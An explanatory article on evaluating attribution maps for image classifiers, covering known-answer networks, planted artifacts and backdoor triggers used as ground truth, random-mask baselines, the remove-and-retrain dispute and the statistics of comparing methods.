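| Grad-CAM, IBA and extremal perturbation | pass on positive pixels, with a smoothed answer key |

Grad-CAM weights the channels of a late convolutional layer by their gradients, and IBA restricts the information that passes through a hidden layer. These two methods and extremal perturbation cannot give a pixel a negative score, so the researchers tested all three only on positive pixels.

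The baseline result matters most for perturbation tests. Moving the baseline from (20, 20, 20) to black alone made Integrated Gradients fail, because the path from black to the image passes through colors that switch on the extra channels. In a trained network, nobody knows which color is neutral, or whether a neutral color exists.

Zhang and colleagues treat a pass as weak evidence and a failure as strong evidence, since a single counterexample disproves the claim that a method works on every network. A failure is weaker evidence about a particular trained network, because these detectors respond to one exact color and are flat everywhere else, which is unusually hard for derivative-based methods.

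### Checking the perturbation tests against the answer

Researchers can use the same network to judge the tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by F1, then by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, the correlation test that Ancona and colleagues introduced. All three tests replaced pixels with black. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the F1 ranking.

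The published correlations are much higher without the unfamiliar-input effect. However, they don't match the rankings printed in the paper's appendix, and recalculating them from those rankings gives different values:

| Test | Published, with effect | Published, without | Recalculated, with effect | Recalculated, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
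| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Both versions support the paper's conclusion that unfamiliar replacement pixels make the tests less reliable. But the comparison leaves the size of the effect uncertain, because the answer key changes along with the network. The key contains only pixels that favor the winning color when the effect is present, but all relevant pixels when it is absent. The deletion test ranks the eight methods in the same order in both cases, so the whole rise in its correlation comes from the new key. If the F1 ranking for all relevant pixels is used in both cases, the correlations with the effect become 0.50, 0.67 and 0.40, and only the insertion test's correlation rises noticeably when the effect is removed. According to the appendix, the network described as free of the effect still has the extra channels, which adds to the uncertainty.

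The insertion and deletion tests were clearly misleading about Integrated Gradients. With the effect present, it came first on both tests but seventh out of eight on the answer key. One likely reason is that the method used black as its baseline and the tests used black as their replacement color, although the paper is inconsistent about which baseline this version used. A shared color can make a method score well on a test even when its map is poor.

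The three correlations were 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00 in a simpler network, which counts the white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Black is the true background here, so the replacement causes no disturbance. But removing 30 white pixels would leave the output unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues adapted the tests to change one pixel at a time and count the steps at which the output changed. That count equals the number of white pixels changed, and the answer key consists of the same white pixels, so near-perfect agreement was almost guaranteed.

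### Cutting image regions off from the output

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele take a trained network and cut some of its connections, so that parts of the image can't affect a given class score. They place four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and measure how much of a map's positive score falls on the photograph that belongs to the class being explained:

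$$L = \frac{\text{positive score inside the correct photograph}}{\text{positive score in the whole grid}}.$$

A map that spreads its scores evenly gets 0.25. In an ordinary grid test, the class score can depend on all four photographs. If two of them show different breeds of dog, a map for one breed may also highlight the other dog, and the network may have used both.

Rao and colleagues' test, DiFull, removes this ambiguity by processing each photograph separately and giving each its own classification step, so three of the photographs can't influence the class score. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class. This exposes methods that highlight anything typical of the class, whether or not the network used it.

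In an extended version of the paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and Schiele point out that a patch whose pixels are replaced with zeros can still influence the network through its shape and position. Cutting the patch's connections prevents this.

The experiments used 2,000 maps per method on VGG11 and ResNet18, computed from photographs that each network had classified with at least 99% confidence. Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect on DiFull, inevitably, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well there, because covering a disconnected photograph changes nothing. On the ordinary grid, the gradient-based methods, applied to the input pixels, were almost as likely to put positive scores outside the correct photograph as inside it.

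Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It averages gradients over the whole grid, so its map can't separate the copy that produced the score from the other one. RISE, which estimated scores from the network's output under 1,000 random masks, localized well for about half the images and gave noisy maps for the rest. The misplaced highlights are definite errors, because those pixels could not have affected the score.

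The 2023 version found the same trends in deeper convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152. It also added LRP, which could outperform every other method, but only with carefully chosen propagation rules. Both versions compare all methods at the same layer, which narrows several of the gaps between the methods.

DiFull can't measure how a map distributes its scores within the connected photograph, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A gradient map that scattered its scores at random within that photograph would still get full marks.

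### Planting a feature that the model must use

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) changed the training data, rather than the network, so that an accurate model had to use a known feature. Adding a watermark to all images of one class isn't enough, because the model could still rely on the original content. They checked an earlier dataset in which the background perfectly predicted whether a photograph showed a dog or a bird, and found that a model trained on it could classify accurately from either the background or the animal alone.

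They solve this by first weakening the link between the original content and the label. They start with photographs of two similar bird species and assign each photograph a new label at random. Then they add an artifact, such as a watermark, blur or a shift in hue, to every photograph with the positive label. The bird no longer predicts the label, so a model that ignored the artifact would be right only half the time. On 200 test images, the chance of such a model reaching 95% accuracy is below $10^{-40}$.

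Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all of a map's score should fall in the region where the artifact can appear. SHAP did best of the five methods, with 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Random scores would put 40% there, so SHAP was about halfway between chance and a perfect result.

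The 69% can't be judged without considering the size of the region. Expecting 100% may also be a little too strict, because the bird could still change the class score slightly without changing the predicted label. That probably doesn't explain a shortfall of 31 percentage points.

The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence led the model to choose the negative label. For most combinations of method and artifact, the share of the score in the correct region also did not consistently rise as training made the model more accurate and therefore more dependent on the artifact. Such maps could easily fail to reveal a shortcut that the model uses.

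In a similar experiment on beer reviews, the researchers assigned labels at random and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifier reached over 97% accuracy, but only 8.6% of its attention weight fell on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. The attention weight on articles averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs. The classifier was a recurrent network with one attention layer, so the result doesn't transfer directly to vision transformers, but it is a good reason to test attention weights before treating them as an attribution map.

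In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) develop this idea with backdoors, trigger patterns that a network has learned to associate with a chosen class. To test a map, they take an image containing the trigger and replace the highlighted pixels with those from a clean copy of the same image. If the map is good, the trigger's effect should disappear quickly. Because the replacements are real pixels, the image stays much closer to the training data than it would with zeros or noise.

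### People predicting what an occlusion will do

The experiments above test maps of class scores. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict how a change to an image would affect a hidden unit. Each unit was a channel of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, with its activation averaged over all positions.

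For each unit, they took a photograph that strongly activated it and covered different places in turn with a 90 × 90 pixel square, filled with the average color of the pixels beneath it. They kept the versions with the highest and lowest activation. A participant saw both and predicted which would activate the unit more. The network's measured response determined the correct answer, so this was a deletion test in which people made the prediction.

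Participants first saw nine reference images meant to show what the unit responds to, except for a control group, which saw none. The study had 323 online participants and more than 12,000 trials. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Synthetic images optimized to excite the unit | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that strongly excite it | 67% | 73% |
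| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |

The references helped a little, but no kind was significantly better than another. Simple rules that ignored the unit did almost as well. Always choosing the image whose main object was less covered was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the image where the square covered the lower-contrast area.

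The blurred photographs are the nearest equivalent to an attribution map in this study, because they show people where the important evidence is. They gave no advantage over the full photographs, which suggests that knowing the right location in a few examples isn't enough to predict a unit's response to a new image. But people didn't see the important regions highlighted in the photograph they had to judge, so the experiment doesn't measure how useful a map of that photograph would be.

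Results varied widely between units, and people tended to do better when the two occlusions had very different effects. One large square is also imprecise, since it may cover only part of the evidence or several cues at once. The low scores may therefore partly reflect units that no reference image could explain because they respond to no nameable feature.

### A known answer for a hidden unit

Rao and colleagues had to cut connections to stop parts of the image from influencing a class score. A hidden unit in a convolutional network often has this property already, because pixels outside its receptive field can't affect it. A researcher could use this to build a simple test:

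1. Choose a unit whose receptive field covers a small part of the photograph, such as the window of 41 × 41 pixels described earlier.
2. Put an object that excites the unit inside the window and a second copy outside it.
3. Compute the map and measure what share of its score falls inside the window. An even spread over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would give 3%, and any score outside is an error.
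4. Replace everything outside the window with zeros, sign-inverted pixels and Gaussian noise in turn. The activation should not change at all.

The last step checks the test itself. If the activation changes, the code may contain a mistake, or a layer may link distant positions, for example by rescaling each channel according to its average over the whole image. Such a layer makes the true receptive field larger than the filter sizes imply.

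This test has the same weakness as DiFull. Gradient maps and SRD trace only the connections that lead to the unit, so they give pixels outside the window a score of exactly zero and pass automatically. The test can expose errors in methods that estimate scores from random masks of the whole photograph, or that enlarge a coarse map and blur it across the window's border. It can't show whether a map's scores inside the window are correct.

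Researchers could get the missing answers from the hand-set network of Zhang and colleagues. In the version with uniform weights and no extra channels, each hidden unit in the counting layers counts the pixels of a certain color in its window. Suppose a unit counts orange pixels in a 6 × 6 window that contains 10 of them. A mask that keeps those 10 leaves the activation at 10 whether the other pixels become black, inverted or noisy, as long as none turns orange. On average, a mask that keeps 10 random pixels retains 2.8 orange ones, so the activation falls by 72%. With the extra channels connected, researchers could also measure how much unfamiliar replacements distort the test. But these channels respond almost equally to any unfamiliar color, so they couldn't show which of the three perturbation types distorts the test least in a trained network.

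Experiments on vision transformers need a different design because every token can use information from the whole image. Results from convolutional networks may also not apply to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight architectures and found that Grad-CAM and related methods had limited robustness on transformers with global attention.

One way to know the true driver in a transformer is to plant a backdoor trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček et al., 2026) identifies a direction in the hidden activations that represents such a trigger. Changing the activations or weights along that direction consistently altered the backdoor's effect, which is good evidence that the network uses the direction. A researcher could take the strength of the activation along this direction as the target, compute its attribution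 map and check whether the map highlights the trigger. Replacing the trigger with the clean pixels beneath it would show how much the target depends on the trigger.

This test would work best when the trigger is a small patch in a fixed place. Karayalçin and colleagues also studied stealthy triggers spread across the image. The network processes these differently, and they leave no compact region for a map to highlight. A patch is also easier to find than most natural features, because an attacker designs it to have a strong and consistent effect. A method that missed the patch would be hard to trust on the same network's other features, but finding it would be only modest evidence that the method can trace something like the spilled pills.

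## Random baselines

A change in activation means little until it is compared with the change caused by random masks that keep the same number of pixels and use the same replacement for the rest. Suppose a mask keeps the top tenth of a map's pixels and the hidden vector changes by 0.4 in relative distance. If random masks change the vector by 0.9, the map has picked out pixels that matter. If they also change it by 0.4, the map did no better than chance, and the vector may just be hard to disturb.

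In an early comparison of this kind, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*) replaced the pixels of small photographs with random colours, one after another, and tracked the class score. On average over 5,000 images, the class score fell faster when they started with the pixels with the highest LRP scores than when they replaced pixels in random order or started with the lowest. Replacing any pixels tends to lower a class score, so the random order shows how much the score falls without using a map.

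A normalised score puts the comparison into one number:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change with the map's mask}}{\text{average change with random masks}}.$$

A score of 1 means the activation did not change, 0 means the map did as well as chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance.

### The four-pixel unit against chance

The linear unit with weights (2, 1, −1, 3) and input (1, 2, 1, 0) has only six masks that keep two pixels, so we can calculate the random average exactly. Mask A keeps pixels 1 and 2, and mask B keeps pixels 1 and 4. With squared changes and $\sigma = 1$, the results are:

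| Perturbation type | Average over all six masks | Score of mask A | Score of mask B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Sign inversion | 18 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian replacement | 12 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 7.5 | −0.33 | 0.73 |

Mask A is far better than chance under zeroing, about equal to it under Gaussian replacement and worse under added noise. The result also depends on the noise level $\sigma$. Under Gaussian replacement, mask A's squared change is $1 + 10\sigma^2$ and the random average is $4.5 + 7.5\sigma^2$, so mask A is better than chance when $\sigma$ is below about 1.18 and worse above that. A claim that a map "beats random" is therefore incomplete without the perturbation type and the noise level.

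The score also depends on the distance we choose. If we use absolute changes instead of squared ones, the random average under zeros is 1.83 and mask A scores 0.45 instead of 0.78.

Even the 0.78 overstates how well mask A does compared with random masks. Under zeros, the squared changes for the six masks are 16, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. Mask A is one of the three that give 1, so a random mask has an even chance of matching it. The average is high mainly because of the mask that gives 16. Researchers should therefore also report the share of random masks that do at least as well as the map.

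### When chance is too easy to beat

In a convolutional network, most pixels in a random mask drawn from the whole photograph are wasted because they fall outside the unit's receptive field. A field of 60 × 60 pixels covers 7.2% of a 224 × 224 photograph. A random mask with a 5% budget keeps about 5% of the field. A mask with the same budget placed entirely inside the field keeps about 70% of it, regardless of which pixels in the field are chosen.

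If every pixel in the field contributes equally to a linear unit, replacing the pixels outside a mask with zeros lowers the activation by 95% on average for random masks and by 30% for any mask placed inside the field. A map with random numbers inside the field and zeros outside would therefore score 0.68 in absolute changes. Gradient maps and SRD automatically put zeros outside the field, so they would get this score even if they ranked the pixels inside it at random. If the random masks are also drawn from inside the field, the score drops to 0, as it should.

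The centre of the receptive field gives a similar advantage. In the 7 × 7 window of three stacked 3 × 3 convolutions, the central 3 × 3 block contains 18% of the pixels but accounts for 50% of the paths to the unit. If contributions are proportional to path counts, keeping only that block lowers the activation by half, while keeping nine random pixels lowers it by 82% on average. The block scores 0.38 even though its position does not depend on the image.

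### Scattered pixels and connected patches

Random pixels are scattered across the image, while the top pixels of many maps form a few connected regions. This arrangement does not affect a linear unit, which only sums the pixels' contributions, but the small filters at the start of a deep network respond very differently to the two arrangements.

With a 10% budget, a scattered mask has about a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping all nine pixels of a given 3 × 3 window. Almost no window survives intact, so the first layer loses edges and textures everywhere. A connected square of 71 × 71 pixels uses the same budget and leaves 4,761 windows intact. Scattered pixels preserve the picture's coarse layout because they sample all of it, while the square loses that layout, but a network trained on ordinary photographs may not be able to use it.

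The advantage reverses in a deletion test. Deleting 4,000 scattered pixels from a photograph damages about 53% of its 3 × 3 windows, while deleting a square of nearly the same area damages about 9%. *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* (Nam and Lee, 2022) shows the effect on a classifier of erasing 4,000 pixels from a photograph of a guenon, a kind of monkey. The classifier still recognised the animal when the pixels came from two maps that concentrate on the face, but labelled the image "shower cap" when the pixels were random.

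Nam and Lee infer that networks are more vulnerable to scattered noise than to damage in one place. One photograph is weak evidence for that, and the face may not have been necessary, but the window counts also support the inference. The counts suggest that random pixels are a hard baseline to beat in a deletion test but an easy one in a preservation test, where a map with connected regions can score better because of its shape alone.

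### Baselines closer to the map

A researcher can remove these advantages one at a time by giving the baseline more of the map's own properties.

| Baseline | What a map shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| Random pixels in the whole image | at least that its pixels lie in the receptive field |
| Random pixels inside the receptive field | that some parts of the field matter more, perhaps only the centre |
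| Random connected patches inside the field | that its advantage isn't only a connected shape |
| Shifted copies of the map | that the mask is in the right place |
| Gaussian blob centred on the field | that its advantage isn't only a preference for the centre |
| The same unit's map for another image | that it depends on this image |
| A map from a network with random weights | that it depends on what the network learned |

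Random patches should match the map's mask in the number and size of its pieces, since one large square and ten small ones leave different numbers of windows intact. Copies of the mask shifted by a random distance match automatically, because the outline, holes and stray pixels all move together. But a region 40 pixels wide can move at most 20 pixels inside a 60-pixel field, so every copy overlaps the original position and keeps some of the right pixels, which makes the baseline harder to beat.

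A Gaussian blob with a hard cut-off is a disc, whatever the width of the Gaussian. To imitate a unit's effective receptive field more closely, a researcher can draw pixels at random with probabilities that follow the Gaussian. A transformer's architecture doesn't favour the centre in this way, but photographers tend to place their subjects in the middle of the picture, so a central blob is still a useful baseline for transformers.

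A map of the same unit for another image can serve as a baseline that has the unit's typical regions and shapes but not the content of the image under test. Using several other images is best, since any one of them may happen to have a similar layout. A map for a different unit on the same image is also worth trying, because it helps identify methods that highlight the main object regardless of which unit they are explaining.

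A correct map can fail to beat a strong baseline. If the evidence for a unit lies in the centre of its receptive field, a correct map and a centred disc will keep much the same pixels. The test then can't distinguish a method that found the evidence from one that always highlights the centre, so the researcher needs images in which the evidence lies elsewhere.

### Maps from a network with random weights

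In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a check on attribution maps that uses random weights and doesn't perturb the image. They replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each step. A map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient backwards but discards negative values at each ReLU, gave almost the same map regardless of how many layers were randomized. Some of the maps in the study also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

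For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score still resembled the original. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply by the pixel value (or its distance from the baseline), so a pixel equal to the baseline scores zero under any weights, and the image's outline stays visible in the map.

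For a hidden unit, the randomisation check should start at the unit's own layer and work down. The layers above don't affect the unit's map, so randomising them would leave every map unchanged and make every method appear to fail. Reading the unit's value before its ReLU also helps, because a unit with random weights may be inactive on the image and then has no gradient to trace.

The randomised map, computed with random weights, can also serve as a baseline mask. The researcher keeps its top pixels and measures the activation change in the trained network. This baseline reproduces the receptive field, much of the centre bias and any edges the method copies from the photograph. A guided backpropagation map would score close to 0 against it, because the two masks would be nearly the same. For gradient times input, the baseline is much harder to beat if both masks ignore the signs of the scores.

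A method can pass the original check and still be wrong, because its map could change completely with the weights yet be incorrect both before and after. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) therefore treat the check as a requirement and also run perturbation tests.

### Methods that lost to a random order

The best-known result with a random baseline comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to know whether maps of class scores find the informative pixels, without testing a network on images unlike its training data. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

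1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new ResNet50 from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. A better map leads to lower accuracy.

On ImageNet, a network retrained on photographs with a random 90% of their pixels missing reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% on whole photographs. Without retraining, accuracy on such images was 0.5%. The images still contained most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

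This also affects the normalised score. A preservation test with a 10% budget runs a fixed network on such images whenever it draws a random mask. If hidden units degrade as the class score does, the average random change mostly measures how much scattered pixels disrupt the network, and only partly how much information the mask removes.

Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random order on three datasets and at every fraction. They were also no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages each map over 15 noisy copies of the image, did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad beat the random order by a wide margin: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

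Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial example in which only 4 of 16 input numbers carry information. They tested the worst possible ranking by removing the 12 useless numbers first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, as it would for a good ranking, but retraining kept it level until all 12 were gone.

### The dispute over remove and retrain

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues dispute the verdict on these methods in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). They argue that ROAR unrealistically assumes that removing the pixels most important to a network leaves almost no information about the class. A trained network may ignore informative pixels, as AttributionLab showed with hand-designed images. If a map correctly gives those pixels low scores, ROAR leaves them in the image, and the retrained network learns to use them.

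Their main example is the "sign issue". ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attribution scores first, so pixels with large negative scores stay longest, and many of them lie on the object. Suppose a network scores "van" and "bus" equally until wheels raise the score for "van" by 1 and the score for "bus" by 2. The probability of "van" then falls from 50% to 27%. The wheels get a negative attribution for "van", even though they are evidence of a van and a retrained network could use them to recognise one.

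Cai and colleagues first reproduced the original finding on three small image datasets, where every method they tried did worse than random. They then reversed the procedure, keeping only the top-ranked pixels for retraining. In this reversed test, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets.

To reduce compute, they also proposed freezing the hidden layers and retraining only the final classification layer, on a tenth of the training images. For ImageNet, they used the area between two removal curves, as Brocki and Chung did, but they plotted accuracy and ignored the signs of the scores when removing the most important pixels first. An area of 0 is chance level.

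| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient times input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients is clearly better than chance on the convolutional network but hardly better on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel along its straight path. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs score 0, although changing either alone would change the output. Adding noise to the path avoids this, which may be why the smoothed version does well on both networks. Validating Integrated Gradients on a ResNet is therefore not enough to show that it works on SwinT.

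The sign issue probably explains part of the original result. Squaring the scores ranks pixels by magnitude, regardless of sign. Hooker and colleagues had already tried this on the three basic methods, and it moved them from below chance to slightly above it. The methods still fell far short of SmoothGrad-Squared, so signs can't explain the whole result.

The argument for keeping pixels instead of removing them is weaker. Cai and colleagues count it in favour of their tests that Integrated Gradients wins, as theory leads them to expect, but whether the theory holds for real networks is what such a test should decide. The evidence on how well the reversed procedure separates methods is also mixed. Hooker and colleagues tried it and found that all methods landed in a narrow range. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, found the opposite on the small photographs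 of CIFAR-10:

| Ranking | Remove and retrain (lower is better) | Keep and retrain (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.543 | 0.419 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

RectGrad, the method Kim, Seo and colleagues proposed, passes the gradient back only through units that contribute strongly. The best and worst of the rankings they tested differ by 0.018 when pixels are removed and by 0.107 when pixels are kept. The two random values add up to 1 because removing a random part of an image is the same as keeping a random part. The plain gradient was again no better than chance. However, they set the lower scores of competing maps to zero. This left the affected pixels tied, with no order among them, which may have pulled those maps towards the random value.

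Retraining also lets a network learn from the outline of the mask. If a map for "giraffe" keeps a tall, narrow region, the region's shape reveals the class whatever pixels it contains. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that this leakage can severely distort scores and is significant for popular methods on real data. A random mask has no such outline, so the leakage biases the comparison with chance in the map's favor when the test rewards high accuracy and against it when the test rewards low accuracy.

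Smoothness also affects a map's ROAR score. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own, more detailed maps, and blurring the detailed maps closed the gap. A theorem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) gives reason to doubt this improvement. Given the image, no processing of a map can increase the information it carries about another quantity, so blurring can't have added information about the network. The improvement could still be real, because a map and its exact reverse carry the same information but only one of them ranks the pixels correctly. Blurring could have put existing information into a better order, or it could have given the mask a shape that scores well on ROAR.

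Different groups have also reached opposite conclusions with the same procedure. RectGrad ranked first in its inventors' ROAR test, but Khakzar and colleagues ran ROAR too and report that the pixels RectGrad highlights are not important for the model.

One remedy is to train a single network on masked images and use it to evaluate every method. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) does this with masks that depend on neither the class nor the attribution method, so the masks' outlines contain no information about the class. This training can still change the hidden units. Cai and colleagues avoid this by freezing the hidden layers. But their accuracy measure shows only whether the last layer can still separate the classes, and a hidden vector can change a lot without affecting that.

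### Random maps as a check on the tests

A random map can also reveal a bad test. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) ran four tests of class-score maps on 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network. They included a map of random numbers and a map from an edge detector alongside 14 attribution methods. They expected a sound test to rank the random map last and the edge map second to last.

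| Test | Cases with the random map last | Cases with the edge map second to last | Average for the random map | Average for Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| Insertion into a black image | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 0.302 | 0.694 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.528 | 0.786 |
| Their own test | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.281 | 0.477 |

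The random map scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on average in the deletion test. The difference is tiny compared with the variation between cases, but in a useful test Grad-CAM should have scored clearly better. Grad-CAM did score much better when pixels were inserted into a black image. The window counts predict this pattern, since deleting scattered pixels does a lot of damage while inserting them restores little.

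Nieradzik and colleagues propose a test that changes every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and then undoes the changes in the order given by the map. The test uses no black pixels, the image looks the same throughout, and the class score rises smoothly.

This test is biased towards gradient maps for the same reason that tests with added Gaussian noise are. For a linear unit, a shift of size $\epsilon$ in the most harmful direction lowers the output by $\epsilon\sum|w_i|$, so ranking pixels by the size of the gradient is optimal. In the published averages, SmoothGrad came first with 0.562 and the plain gradient second with 0.544, but the plain gradient came last of the 14 methods on both insertion tests. A high score on this test is therefore little evidence that the chosen pixels can preserve an activation on their own.

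Requiring the random map to come last is also too strict, because it assumes that all 14 methods are better than chance, which is one of the things a test should measure. A weaker, safer requirement is that a test should not repeatedly rank random numbers above methods that have passed checks with known answers.

### How many random masks, and how to compare them

The random average is an estimate. For the four-pixel unit under zeros, the squared changes have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 5.3. With 10 random masks, the average has a standard error of about 1.7, and mask A's score could easily fall anywhere between 0.64 and 0.84. With 100 masks, the standard error is about 0.5, and the score falls between roughly 0.75 and 0.80.

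Studies vary widely in how many runs they average. Kim, Seo and colleagues used 50 random orders for each of 100 images when they switched off hidden activations on the object or on the background. Switching off those on the object hurt the classifier's performance more. In their retraining experiments, they trained only three networks per setting, which is too few to interpret the gap of 0.001 between the gradient and the random order.

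A paired comparison, which takes the difference between the map and chance on each image and then averages these differences, makes far better use of the data than comparing the two overall averages. Suppose random masks change the activation by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three images, and the map's masks change it by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The averages, 0.6 and 0.5, differ by much less than the spread between images, but the map is better by exactly 0.1 on every image. With Gaussian replacement, the researcher should also use the same noise image for the map's mask and the random mask, so that a favorable noise image helps both.

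Ratios need more care than differences when averaged across images. The three images have scores of 0.11, 0.17 and 0.33, which average 0.20, but dividing the average changes gives 0.17. If random masks barely change the activation on one image, its ratio can become very large and dominate the average. Averaging the changes first and dividing once is more stable.

More images usually help more than more masks per image. Let the map's true advantage vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let the change from a single random mask vary around that image's average with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $K$ random masks, the measured advantage on one image has a standard deviation of

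$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + \frac{0.2^2}{K}},$$

which is 0.22 for one mask, 0.12 for 10 and 0.10 for 100. Going from 10 masks to 100 makes the test almost ten times as expensive and removes little of the uncertainty.

A claim about a single image needs more masks. If the map beats all 19 random masks, the chance that a random mask would have done the same is 1 in 20. Lowering that chance to 1 in 100 takes 99 masks. A researcher who tests 1,000 units this way at the 5% level should expect about 50 to pass by luck.

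Results from the same unit tend to resemble each other, so 50 images for each of 100 units don't give 5,000 independent measurements. To generalise to other units in the layer, the researcher should average the paired differences within each unit and then calculate the uncertainty from the 100 averages.

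## Matching the conditions when methods are compared

Two attribution methods can get different scores because the researcher treated their maps differently, even when neither map ranks the pixels better. One map may have kept more pixels, used a coarser grid or covered a shorter part of the network. These effects can be larger than the real difference between the methods, and averaging over more images or units doesn't remove them.

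### Pixel budget

One way to turn a map into a mask is to keep every pixel whose score exceeds a fixed fraction of the maximum. This keeps more pixels for diffuse maps than for concentrated ones. If a map's scores fall evenly from 1 to 0 across the pixels, a threshold of 0.5 keeps half of them. Squaring the scores or raising them to the fourth power doesn't change the ranking, but the same threshold then keeps only 29% or 16% of the pixels. If every pixel contributes equally to a linear unit, zeroing the pixels outside the mask lowers the unit's activation by 50% for the original map, 71% for the squared map and 84% for the fourth-power map.

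Keeping the same number of top-ranked pixels from every map removes this effect. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses such a top-k rule to select features by their attribution scores. A similar problem arises in language models, where methods whose scores are distributed differently can remove different amounts of information from a text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by normalising for the expected loss.

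The budget doesn't fully determine the mask when scores tie. A method that sets negative scores to zero may leave only 6% of the pixels with positive scores. With a budget of 10%, the software has to pick the other 4% from the pixels that scored zero, and a sort that keeps tied pixels in image order would take them from the top edge of the photograph. The researcher should break ties at random, using the same random order for every method.

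Comparing methods at a single budget may not show which one finds smaller regions. The researcher can therefore test several budgets and also report the smallest one at which the activation change falls below a chosen level, such as 0.2. A method that reaches this level with 5% of the pixels has found a more compact region than one that needs 20%.

### Map resolution

Kim and colleagues produced SRD maps on three grids, enlarged them all to 224 × 224 pixels, and then computed the Fidelity score described earlier. Their comparison includes LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, on two of the grids.

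| Method | Grid | Fidelity on VGG16 | Fidelity on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRD | 7 × 7 | 0.179 | 0.130 |
| SRD | 28 × 28 | 0.206 | 0.142 |
| SRD | 224 × 224 | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| LayerCAM | 7 × 7 | 0.175 | 0.128 |
| LayerCAM | 28 × 28 | 0.199 | 0.135 |

On VGG16, SRD's Fidelity falls by two-thirds from 28 × 28 to full resolution, whereas SRD and LayerCAM never differ in Fidelity by more than 0.007 on the same grid. SRD's rank on VGG16 also depends on the grid. Its 28 × 28 version ranks first overall, but SRD is only third of seven among the 7 × 7 maps and fourth of eight among the full-resolution maps.

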